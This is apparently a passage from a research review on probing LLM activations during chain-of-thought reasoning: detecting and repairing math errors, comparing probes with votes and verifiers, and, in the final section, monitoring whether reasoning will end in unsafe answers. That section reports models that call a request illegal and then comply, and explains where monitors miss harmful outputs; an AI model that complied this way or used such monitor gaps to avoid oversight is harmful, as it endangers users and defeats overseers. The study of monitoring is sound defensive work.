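These examples are good evidence that individual features can influence which operation the model performs. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the graph patterns play a causal role in errors, since the researchers changed a single feature and not the overall pattern. We also can't tell from two chosen examples how often the method works. Zhao and colleagues call the first a proof of concept and say the whole method takes too much computation for routine use.

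The two repairs also needed opposite changes to the multiplication features, weakening them in one problem and strengthening them in the other, so no fixed rule would have worked for both. The researchers had to work out which operation the model should have used, and a monitor would need a way to do that without knowing the answer.

### Guiding a chain back toward the usual path

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* takes a more automatic approach. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and recorded the activation just before each new step. The activations of right and wrong chains differed mainly near the end. Between the last step and the marker for the final answer, the activation moved 115.0 units in right chains and 101.6 in wrong ones.

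A classifier using these late activations predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.63 for early ones. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, so length doesn't explain the result. But the classifier needs the activation at the answer marker, so it can flag an error only after the model has finished reasoning, before the answer appears.

The researchers used this warning to decide when to insert text that would make the model continue. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

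| Inserted text | On every problem | Only after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| "Step" | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| "Let me double-check this step by step." | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| "Wait, let me double check." | −30.5 | −0.7 |
| "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully." | −36.0 | −0.6 |

The paper emphasizes improvements of up to 35 points over inserting the text every time. Most of that gain comes from leaving right answers alone. The best insertion gained 0.9 points over inserting nothing. It fixed 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the classifier had flagged and made 14 right answers wrong.

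The second method acts during the reasoning. From correct training examples, the researchers computed the average activation μ(j) before each step j, after compressing the activations to 128 numbers. For a new chain with compressed activation z(j), they measured

deviation at step j = length of z(j) − μ(j)

and also kept a running total. If either exceeded a threshold, they moved the activation toward μ(j). The method can therefore respond both to a sudden jump and to a gradual drift.

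Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems the model answered in six steps, and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those it answered in seven. It didn't change on problems with two, three or five steps, and it fell by 1.2 points on those with four and 3.2 points on those with eight. The paper gives the share of wrong answers fixed and right answers kept for each length. Those shares imply that the method fixed about 49 wrong answers and made about 36 right answers wrong overall, a net gain of roughly one point.

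The six-step result is hard to attribute to chance, since it works out to 14 answers fixed and one broken. But it's unclear why the method helps with six steps but not five. An average over many problems can't contain the solution to any one of them, so where the method helps, it presumably returns the model to a state in which its own computation works better. Comparing the method with random pushes of the same size would show whether the usual path matters or whether any small disturbance can correct some of these chains.

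### Which errors can a model fix?

If many repairs fail because the model can't do any better, it would help to know in advance which errors it can fix. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* looked for a signal that predicts this in Gemma 3 27B, using 7,227 trivia questions that the model answered without a chain of thought. The researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, even though the model judged 68% of its wrong answers to be correct.

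The probes were trained on the activation at the line break immediately after the first answer. This activation depends only on the text up to that point, so it can't reflect the later request to check the answer. On wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 whether the model would admit the error. The best combination of behavioral measures, such as stated confidence and output probabilities, reached 0.72.

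The more important test covered 856 wrong answers that the model later changed. About a third of the changes produced a right answer. Behavioral measures couldn't predict which ones (0.475), but the probe could to some extent (0.614). The probe's advantage was larger in other tests, where it reached 0.77 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.86 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.81 to 0.86 when the researchers supplied the wrong answers. Because those supplied errors weren't the model's own, the probe may mostly have been detecting whether the model knew the right answer.

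The researchers also tested whether the signal affects behavior. They replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages, which nearly eliminated the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break in one middle layer brought back about 74% of that ability. This patch worked where Yuan and colleagues' failed, and one likely reason is that the activation came from the same text and went back to the same position. Replacing only the line break's activation with an average had almost no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

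This is good causal evidence that the signal helps the model judge an answer. The study doesn't show that the same signal produces the successful correction, and it didn't test long reasoning. The researchers hypothesize that reasoning models may have learned to use this signal in the middle of a trace to decide when to backtrack.

### When detection leads to repair

Whether acting on a warning helps depends on more than the quality of the detector:

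net gain = (wrong answers flagged × share fixed) − (right answers flagged × share broken)

In the "Step" experiment, the classifier flagged about 162 answers, of which 90 were wrong and 72 right. Continuing the reasoning fixed 29% of the wrong ones and broke 19% of the right ones, for a net gain of 12. At those rates, the intervention helps only if at least 40% of the flagged answers are wrong. A harsher intervention such as "Wait" breaks more right answers, so it needs a much more precise detector. In the re-prompting test by Sun and colleagues, false alarms only wasted computing time, but re-prompting fixed few of the flagged errors.

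A detector can also find real errors that don't decide the outcome. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put a wrong earlier result into chains of arithmetic. Their probe told corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but it was no better than chance at predicting in which corrupted chains the error would cause a failure. Having the model rewrite the corrupted step greatly reduced the number of warnings but didn't improve accuracy. Correcting the error could gain little, because the non-reasoning models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems without it, and inserting it lowered accuracy by just 4 to 8 points. The best of the three repairs, in which the probe chose among several continuations, fixed four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B.

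Detecting an error is therefore most likely to lead to a correction when the model slipped on something it can usually do, and when retrying does little harm to correct work. Many failures aren't like this, and the same model would rarely succeed by retrying the attempts that Subhnil and colleagues found hopeless from the start. A useful monitor would have to estimate both whether a step is wrong and whether the model could do it better. The trivia experiments suggest that activations contain some information about each, but none of these studies combined the two estimates to decide when to intervene in a chain of thought.

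## Do probes catch wrong answers better than checks on the final answer?

Probes usually identify wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence does. They can't beat a grader who has the right answer, and when a model has attempted a problem several times, a majority vote often chooses among the attempts at least as well as a probe. The highest scores also come from probes applied to finished traces, so those probes are also checks on the final answer. Probes could offer more by predicting a wrong answer before the model gives it, or by identifying the kind of failure, but the evidence that they can do either is weaker.

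### Four checks that wait for the answer

A "check on the final answer" can mean four things. Suppose the model finishes the library problem with 683.

- **Grading.** Someone compares 683 with the known answer, 783.
- **Agreement among samples.** The model solves the problem five times and gets 783, 783, 683, 783 and 738. Only one attempt in five supports 683, and a majority vote returns 783.
- **Stated confidence.** The model rates its own answer, say 5 out of 5.
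- **A probe on the last state.** A classifier takes the activation at the end of the trace and predicts whether 683 is right.

Most correctness probes learn from graded answers, so even a perfect one would only reproduce the grades. A correctness probe is therefore useful only where nobody has an answer key, or before the model has answered. The probe also learns the grader's mistakes. In Subhnil and colleagues' data, for instance, the grader marked some correct yes/no answers wrong because the model wrote "true" instead of "yes".

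The other three checks need no answer key when they run, but they differ in what else they need. Checking agreement takes several full attempts, and the answers have to be short enough to match. Ni and colleagues use eight datasets, including proofs and travel plans, and report a majority vote for only three. Asking the model for its confidence takes almost no extra compute. A probe on the last state also takes little compute to run, but it needs access to the activations and a set of graded examples from the same model.

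### One answer per problem

Yuan and colleagues compared their probe with several of these checks on 200 new MATH problems, using the 3B Qwen model.

| Method | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the trace | 0.953 | one pass over the trace |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 | five attempts |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.721 | one extra question |
| Probe trained without labels | 0.718 | one pass over the trace |
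| Probability of the written text | 0.676 | none |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 | one extra question |

The probe's lead is large on the 3B model, but that is also where the probe worked best. On new problems, it scored 0.72 for the 1.5B Qwen model, 0.74 for the 7B one, 0.81 for Llama and 0.85 for the distilled reasoning model. Yuan and colleagues give the other methods' scores only for the 3B model. If agreement also scored about 0.82 on the other four models, it would beat the probe on three of them.

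The table also doesn't show that following the chain step by step helps, because the best-scoring probe reads the end of a finished trace. When the researchers tested earlier positions in a smaller sample, the score at the first step was 0.787, lower than the score for agreement.

The evidence that probes beat the model's stated confidence is stronger. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. They used one set to train a linear probe on the activation between the chain of thought and the answer, and compared the probe with the model's written confidence score. The probe did better in all 24 comparisons of ranking and calibration. On one set, Qwen3-14B answered only 27% of the questions correctly and its stated scores were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.529, compared with 0.014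 for the probe.

The probe did less well on the hardest set. The other model, an 8B Ministral, got 6% of those questions right, and the probe's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence.

Xi and colleagues also used the probe without running it alongside the model. They replaced the confidence scores in Qwen3-14B's own traces with the probe's scores and fine-tuned the base model on the edited traces. On question sets outside the training data, the calibration error of the stated score fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Stated confidence can therefore reflect much of the probe's information, but models don't report that information well by default.

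### Twelve attempts at one problem

A score that separates right answers from wrong ones should help a model choose among its own attempts. Yuan and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 12 traces per problem and keeping the one with the lowest error score. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and attempts | Random attempt | Probe's choice | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
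| 3B, 3 attempts | 59 | 58 | 63 | 73 |
| 3B, 8 attempts | 60 | 63 | 67 | 84 |
| 3B, 12 attempts | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| 7B, 3 attempts | 71 | 71 | 71 | 84 |
| 7B, 8 attempts | 70 | 73 | 76 | 91 |
| 7B, 12 attempts | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

With 12 attempts from the 3B model, the probe reached 62% and the vote reached 75%, even though the probe beat agreement by 0.13 in AUROC for the same model.

The two results are compatible because ranking answers to different problems is easier than ranking attempts at one problem. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in nine attempts out of ten and a hard one right in one attempt out of ten. A probe that detects only difficulty might score every attempt at the easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right attempt and a wrong one, the probe orders 81 correctly, ties 18 and reverses one. Ties count as half,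 so its AUROC is 0.90. But all ten attempts at the hard problem have the same score, so the probe can't identify the right one.

When Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, their probe did a little better than chance for the 3B model, where the difference between wrong and right traces corresponded to an AUROC of roughly 0.65. The vote uses information that no single trace contains, namely that right answers match each other while wrong ones tend to differ.

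Other studies also find that measures separate right from wrong traces better across questions than within the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examined measures based on output probabilities, such as the difference between the scores of the two most likely tokens. This difference had an AUROC of 0.801 when the right and wrong traces came from different questions and 0.583 when they came from the same one. Because 99% of pairs combined traces from different questions, the overall AUROC was 0.799, which hid the weak performance within questions.

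Xi and colleagues' probe had within-question AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64 in their two models. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt was about as accurate as a majority vote, and well below the share of questions with at least one right attempt. The probe was trained on 10,000 questions, compared with 100 for Yuan and colleagues' probe, which may be why it matched the majority vote while theirs did worse. In a variant of the fine-tuning experiment, Xi and colleagues replaced each attempt's score with the average for its question. Calibration on new datasets improved slightly, to 0.099, even though averaging removed everything the probe had found about individual attempts.

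Even when a probe chooses well among several attempts, simple features of the answers may work as well as the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe on 39 questions where the model's four samples included both right and wrong answers. The probe picked a right answer 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only the answer's length and format picked a right answer 35 times. When all four samples contained a readable answer, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector on 24, a difference too small to be reliable.

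A majority vote fails when most attempts make the same mistake. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) divided problems by whether right answers were a majority among 32 samples. Where they were, the vote was right over 99% of the time on both GSM8K and the *Countdown* number puzzle. Where they were a minority, the vote was right only 39% of the time on *Countdown* and 19% on GSM8K, compared with 20% and 22% for picking at random. On *Countdown*, the paper's trained scorer reduced the vote's overall error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%, but on GSM8K the two were about equal. A probe would add most on problems where right answers are a minority, but it would have to tell right attempts from wrong ones on the same problem, and Yuan and Xi's probes do this poorly.

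### Small probes and large verifiers

Better training seems to help. Ni and colleagues trained their probe, ReProbe, with a label for each step instead of one for the final answer, using about 32,000 traces from 10,800 mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself supplied the labels after seeing the correct answer. The probe is a small transformer that takes as input either the activations from all layers or the attention weights and output scores. Ni and colleagues compared it mainly with process reward models, which judge the text of each step. The largest of these had about 810 times as many parameters as the probe.

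The table shows how well each method found Qwen3-8B's wrong steps, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common wrong steps are.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Probe on activations, labels from R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 |
| Probe on activations, labels from the model itself | 0.498 | 0.667 |

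The probe nearly matched the best large verifier in mathematics and beat it on subjects outside the probe's training data. Training the probe on the model's own labels worked at least as well as training it on R1's, so the probe wasn't simply learning to reproduce R1's labels. But when Ni and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B in its normal reasoning mode, the best large verifier scored much higher than the probe in mathematics (0.748 against 0.631), and the probe scored only slightly higher on the other subjects (0.558 against 0.532).

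They also had Qwen3-8B solve each problem ten times and chose the trace whose worst step had the best score. These are the three datasets for which they report a vote, with accuracy in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 95.6 | 86.8 | 92.7 |
| Majority vote | 97.6 | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Best process reward model | 97.8 | 88.1 | 97.1 |
| Four versions of the probe | 96.1–97.8 | 88.1–88.6 | 95.8–97.1 |

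On GSM8K, only one of the four versions of the probe beat the vote, by 0.2 points. All four beat it on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions, and ScienceQA, which is multiple-choice. These questions have few possible answers, so wrong answers can't spread out much, and voting didn't help at all. The probe's advantage on these two datasets doesn't depend on information missing from the text, because the best process reward model, which uses only the text, did about as well.

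The results were weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, the only model tested this way in its normal reasoning mode. The probe averaged 60.6% accuracy over five datasets, the same as choosing the trace with the highest output probability. The best process reward model reached 63.0%.

Ni and colleagues also used the probe before any answer existed, which no final-answer check can do. Their beam search keeps five partial solutions, samples five possible next steps for each, and keeps the five best of the 25 results. The search averaged 76.6% accuracy over seven datasets with the best version of the probe, and 71.6% with the best process reward model. On MATH, however, every version of the search scored below the 92.4% that the model achieved with a single ordinary attempt.

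The probe and the large verifiers also seem to detect partly different errors, since a simple combination of their scores found wrong steps better than either alone on all three mathematics datasets. The probe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster, but it needs retraining for each model, whereas a process reward model works on any model's text.

### When people can review only a few answers

A reviewer may have time to check only one answer in twenty, and *Auditing the Judge* compares two ways of choosing which answers to check. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered GSM8K and MATH problems, and each then judged whether its own answer was correct. The first method uses the probability the model gave to "yes", and the second uses a probe on the activations just before that verdict. Both methods are therefore checks on the final answer.

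With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught a larger share of the errors than the check on the final answer in all six combinations of model and dataset. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. For a Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, the gain was 9.3 points even though the two methods' AUROCs didn't clearly differ.

The paper proves why AUROC can hide such a difference. If π is the share of wrong answers, then

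average share of errors found = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

where the average runs over every possible budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. AUROC therefore gives as much weight to performance at an 80% budget as at a 5% budget, although nobody with limited time will ever review 80% of the answers.

The advantage was less consistent when the researchers used the score to choose which 10% of GSM8K problems got extra attempts and a vote. The probe beat a random choice in both experiments, but it beat the model's own verdict only when the model was the weaker judge. Probes also lost accuracy when the researchers moved them between GSM8K and MATH, but the token limits and numerical precision changed too.

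### A thousand traces with fifty wrong answers

An alarm's usefulness depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces, 50 of them wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the wrong traces and falsely flags 10% of the right ones would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
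| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are correct. If half of the 1,000 answers had been wrong, as in many test sets, the same detector would have raised 450 flags, 89% of them correct.

A probe whose flags are correct 30% of the time may be good enough for human review. Someone who checks the 135 flagged traces finds 40 of the 50 errors, which leaves an error rate of 1.2% in the remaining traces, compared with 5% overall. But 30% could be too low for an automatic retry. In the earlier experiment, which inserted the word "Step" after a warning to make the model continue, the model fixed 29% of the wrong answers and broke 19% of the right ones. At those rates, retrying the 135 flagged traces would fix about 12 errors and introduce 18 new ones.

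The detector in this example is also better than most. If the scores of right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of wrong traces while flagging 10% of right ones requires an AUROC of about 0.93. With an AUROC of 0.81, catching the same 40 errors would mean about 327 false alarms, and only one flag in nine would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to a probe, a vote or a stated confidence.

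### Three kinds of failure

Subhnil and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They collected 144,000 traces from each model on nearly 36,000 hard mathematics problems, and 20% of the Qwen3-4B traces and 17% of the Qwen3-8B traces were wrong. A grader can identify the wrong traces, but not what to do next. If the problem is too hard for the model, another attempt is a waste. If the attempt was unlucky, a new one may work, and if a single step ruined it, the model could go back to just before that step.

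Their rollouts separate these cases. As before, an attempt counts as unrecoverable once its best reachable value, the highest success rate from that point onward, falls to 0.1 or below. This gives three types of failure. A failure counts as missed if, at the end of the trace, the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. The last column gives the share of each type that the probe missed.

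| Type | When it becomes unrecoverable | Share of wrong traces (4B, 8B) | Missed by the probe (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | before the first step | 56%, 53% | 72%, 80% |
| PIT | at a step partway through | 39%, 38% | 71%, 81% |
| Near miss | never | 5%, 9% | 49%, 47% |

Across all three types, the probe missed about 78% of the 8B model's wrong answers, even though it was well calibrated overall. Lowering the threshold for flagging an answer would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

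The difference between PITs and near misses is harder to attribute to other factors. After the researchers controlled for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start, the 8B probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a PIT than a near miss. For the 4B model the gap was only 3.7 points, below the 8-point threshold they had set in advance for an effect.

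The cause may lie in how the probe was trained rather than in the activations. A second probe used the same activations but learned from rollout success rates for the wrong traces, and it reversed the order. In the 8B model, the original probe gave a PIT a better score than a near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. Perhaps a model that has followed a wrong branch to its end looks more settled than one that could still have ended up right or wrong. This would fit Lu's finding that a correctness direction can track what the model endorses, but nobody has tested the connection.

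The probe also did only slightly better than the text-feature classifier described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.77 to 0.78. That lead is below the 0.05 the researchers had set as the minimum for saying that a probe uses information in the activations. Still, adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04.

One classifier did pass that test, but only on the 8B model. Applied to the transcoder features of a completed wrong trace, it separated capability gaps from PITs with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method without activations. On the 4B model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62, a lead of 0.049. The classifier could help decide whether going back is worth trying, but only after another method has shown that the answer is wrong.

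### Finding the step that ruined the attempt

A probe that located the fatal step of a PIT would do something that no check on the final answer can. Subhnil and colleagues' probes had to beat the length rule mentioned earlier, which knows only the number of steps, L, and guesses

fatal step = f × (L − 1), rounded

where f is a constant fitted on other traces. With f = 0.75, the guess for a trace of 21 steps is step 15. This works fairly well because fatal steps come late, typically 70 to 75% of the way through. A guess counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the right one.

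| Model and probe | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, probe trained to find the fatal step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, same design, separate set of labels | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, probe trained on rollout success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the rule, even though the 4B probe in the top row could process the whole finished trace. An average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the training examples weighted differently, the average led by 1.7 points, and the interval included zero.

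Two flaws in the data may have hurt the probes' performance. First, the labels are noisy, since each depends on 4 to 16 rollouts at about every second step. The researchers labeled 815 of the 4B traces twice, with different numbers of rollouts, and 84 of them got a different failure type the second time. Second, a processing error made the code record activations up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the activation meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis with corrected positions.

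They think the noisy labels matter more, because the averaged probes show that some information about the fatal step is present. But misplaced activations could also weaken a signal without removing it. Misplaced activations could have lowered the 0.81 for detection too, since a probe's accuracy can change so much within a few tokens. The safest reading is that these probes failed to locate the step, and a better-placed probe might succeed.

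Rollouts can locate the step without a probe. A search that tested an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace came within two steps of the label for 80.4% of the PITs. The search used the same rollouts that had defined the labels, so comparing it with the probes isn't fair. It also takes a lot of compute, since every prefix requires several new continuations.

The capability gaps may include some problems that the model could solve, because each rollout stopped at 4,096 tokens while the original traces could run to about 16,000. In Bulut's tests, the effect of such a limit depended on the model. On problems of intermediate difficulty, new attempts by a 3B Ministral model solved 45% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while a Gemma model stayed at 10 to 12% whatever the limit. So when a model keeps failing a problem, the problem may be too hard for it, or the token limit may be too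 low.

### Which failures are worth another attempt?

*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) examines which failed attempts a different kind of retry could rescue. The study used small reasoning models on GSM8K, GPQA and a test of predicting what code does. Its signals come from the models' output probabilities rather than their activations or the meaning of the text.

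An ordinary retry samples from the same probabilities, so a wrong token that the model strongly prefers will usually win again. The researchers therefore also tried mixing in the scores of an earlier version of the model, from before its reasoning training:

mixed score = 0.7 × (model's score) + 0.3 × (earlier version's score)

Suppose the model gives a wrong token a score of 5 and the right one 4, while the earlier version gives them 2 and 5. The mixed scores are 4.1 for the wrong token and 4.3 for the right one, so the right token moves ahead. The mixture was applied at one position or at every position. Another test made the choice of token more random at a single point.

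Of 1,423 problems with failed attempts, an ordinary retry was adequate for 43%, and nothing the researchers tried worked for 20%. For the remaining 37%, retries mostly failed, but at least one other method did clearly better. The researchers then wrote a fixed rule that uses three features of the failed traces' probabilities to choose a method. One feature is whether disagreement with the earlier version is concentrated at one point or spread out.

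On that 37% of problems, the rule raised the rescue rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. On the others, it lowered the rate by 7.2 points, and overall it tied with ordinary retries (37.3% against 37.2%). Getting the 12.2-point gain therefore requires already knowing which problems belong to the subset, and the researchers identified them by trying every method. Choosing the best method for each problem would have rescued 51.4%, so a better predictor could still help a lot. The researchers didn't test whether activations would provide one.

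There may also be little correct reasoning before a located error to reuse. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzed 1,068 failures of a model that was right 27.8% of the time. The method could locate a false equation in 32.9% of the failures, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning to build on. A retry that included the diagnosis recovered 18.5% of the failures, compared with 15.1% for a plain retry.

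The PITs in Subhnil and colleagues' data are more promising in this respect. The typical attempt remained recoverable for at least two-thirds of its length, so going back to the last recoverable step would keep most of the work. But the best reachable value just before the attempt became unrecoverable was usually already low, so even a method that always found this step would often return the model to a point where it would probably fail again.

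## Can probes on the reasoning predict unsafe answers before they are written?

Probes on a model's reasoning can predict unsafe answers well above chance, at least in open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the two main studies, they also outperformed the text monitors they were compared with. But much of the signal comes from the request itself, and the text monitors often had less information. The probes also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data and miss most of the harmful answers that follow a safe-looking chain of thought.

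### People, text monitors and a linear probe

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to five open-weight reasoning models and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the response would be safe. Developers had trained these models on long reasoning, mostly in mathematics and science, which tends to weaken a model's refusals. The chains often contain signs of both refusal and compliance. In one, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the instructions anyway.

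The researchers cut each chain after every sentence, had the model respond from that point, and used an automatic evaluator to label the response safe or unsafe. Their probe was a logistic regression on the last-layer activation at the end of the latest sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. They scored each monitor by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of responses predicted safe that really were safe, and R is the share of safe responses that the monitor predicted to be safe. The table gives F1 in percent for a 7B model on three sets of harmful requests.

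| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the chains | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Classifier for harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe beat the best text monitor by 9 to 19 points here, and by 6 to 12 points on StrongReject with the other four models. Of 1,000 StrongReject responses, about 270 would be safe. If precision and recall are equal, a probe with an F1 of 69% for identifying safe responses would catch 646 of the 730 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 84 safe ones. A text monitor with an F1 of 52% would catch 600 and wrongly flag 130.

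Some of this lead may come from the cutoff each monitor uses to separate safe from unsafe answers. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on a cutoff, and by that measure the probe was no better than the harmful-text classifier on three of the five models. On an 8B Llama model it was worse, at 54.2% against 61.1%.

The text monitors were also weaker than they could have been. GPT-4.1-nano was given no labeled examples, and the harmful-text classifier judges whether the chain is harmful rather than predicting the response. Only ModernBERT, a small language model, was trained for the task on the same data as the probe. Chan and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked it. A stronger fine-tuned text monitor might have narrowed the gap with the probe, as DeBERTa did on the logic task described earlier.

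In a smaller test, seven computer science graduate students read 60 chains. Those who had seen 100 labeled examples averaged an F1 of 52%, and those who had seen none averaged 57%. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, did better than both groups and GPT-4.1, which had those examples in its prompt. The students said that the chains rarely made clear whether the answer would be unsafe, and that cues such as length or the word "illegal" were unreliable. With only 60 chains, the exact ranking of the monitors is uncertain.

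### How much does the request give away?

All of these requests were harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed just by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But a model may refuse some harmful requests more readily than others, and a probe could learn which ones. Chan and colleagues tested their probe before the model had written any of the chain, though they didn't train a separate probe on the prompt. Their probe's F1 was already about 50% at that point, and it rose steadily to between 75% and 80% by the end of the chain.

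Without any reasoning, the probe did about as well as the text monitors did with the chain of thought. Adding the reasoning raised the probe's score by 25 to 30 points. That gain may overstate what the chain contributes, because the probe was trained on activations from inside chains, and one trained on prompts might score higher without the reasoning.

The same request can lead to different outcomes depending on the chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that holding the chain fixed made a model's choice between refusing and complying much less variable. In models distilled from a larger reasoning model, small differences in the chain's first sentence could fully determine the outcome. For those models, a monitor might get most of the available warning very early and from the text.

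Other evidence suggests that an early reading can be falsely reassuring. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe to detect refusal and applied it from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In some models that went on to comply, the refusal score stayed as high as in well-aligned models for most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens. A monitor that stopped halfway would have predicted a refusal.

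The paper interprets the high scores as evidence of an intention to refuse, but the probe may instead have learned to detect harmful subject matter, because the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and the other examples from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high scores show that the model recognized the request as harmful, and it could still comply.

Comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same request would show how much a probe detects beyond the request itself. Bulut made a similar comparison for mathematics, but Chan and colleagues don't report one for safety.

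### A reading at every token

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) followed a probe's output through the whole prompt and chain. The probe predicted whether a classifier called WildGuard would judge the final response harmful. The researchers tested seven open-weight reasoning models on four safety datasets and two mathematics datasets. The safety datasets included many harmless requests, unlike Chan's.

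At each layer, a small network φ turns every token's activation into a shorter vector. The probe then keeps the largest value seen so far in each position of that vector:

u(t) = max over i ≤ t of φ(h(i))

score(t) = w·u(t) + b

Suppose φ gives (0.2, 0.9) for the first token and (0.7, 0.1) for the second. After two tokens, u is (0.7, 0.9). The values in u never fall, but the score can, because some weights in w are negative. The full probe combines the scores from 12 to 14 layers and converts the result to a probability.

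Keeping the maximum is one form of pooling. The researchers compared it with averaging over all tokens so far and with using only the latest token. The table gives AUROCs on WildGuardMix, the main safety dataset, averaged over the seven models.

| Training data | Latest token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations pasted into a fixed template | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| The model's own chains | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

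Single-token readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a monitor's result could be very different if the reading were taken one token later. Pooling keeps evidence from earlier tokens. This agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that information about the answer is located at particular tokens.

Whether pooling is necessary depends on the training data, though Chrabąszcz and colleagues call it necessary. Probes on single tokens did much better when they were trained on the model's own chains, and Chan and colleagues got useful predictions from the last token of a sentence. The choice between averaging and taking the maximum matters less. An earlier version of the paper reported near-chance results for averaging because of a rounding error.

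The probe also beat the text monitors, three language models whose best AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.88 across the seven models. However, the monitors received only the chain, while the probe also used activations from the prompt, which is a large advantage when the data include harmless requests. A classifier based on the probe's readings reached 0.91 from the prompt and the first 5% of the chain (typically about 30 tokens), and 0.94 from the whole chain. Most of the predictive information was therefore available almost immediately, and a probe on the prompt alone might have done nearly as well.

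### What the shape of the curve adds

The readings at successive tokens form a curve. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarized each curve with 55 features, such as its last value, its largest drop, its slope, and the jump between the prompt and the chain of thought. They then trained a second classifier, a random forest, to predict harmful responses from these features.

Suppose the probe's reading starts at 0.8 on an alarming topic and falls to 0.6 as the model decides to refuse, while on a bland topic it starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.5 as the model decides to comply. The refusal still ends with the higher reading, so the final readings rank the two responses in the wrong order, but the direction of change ranks them correctly.

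For each of the seven models, the researchers trained probes on each of the four safety datasets and tested them on all four, giving 112 combinations.

| AUROC of the final reading alone | Combinations | Average gain from curve features | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 17 | 14 |

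The paper's headline gain of 21.7 points comes from the first row. The average gain over all 112 combinations is about 8 points. Weak readings have the most room to improve, and some were worse than guessing. On the Aegis dataset, for example, the final reading for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 0.31, and the curve features raised it to 0.80.

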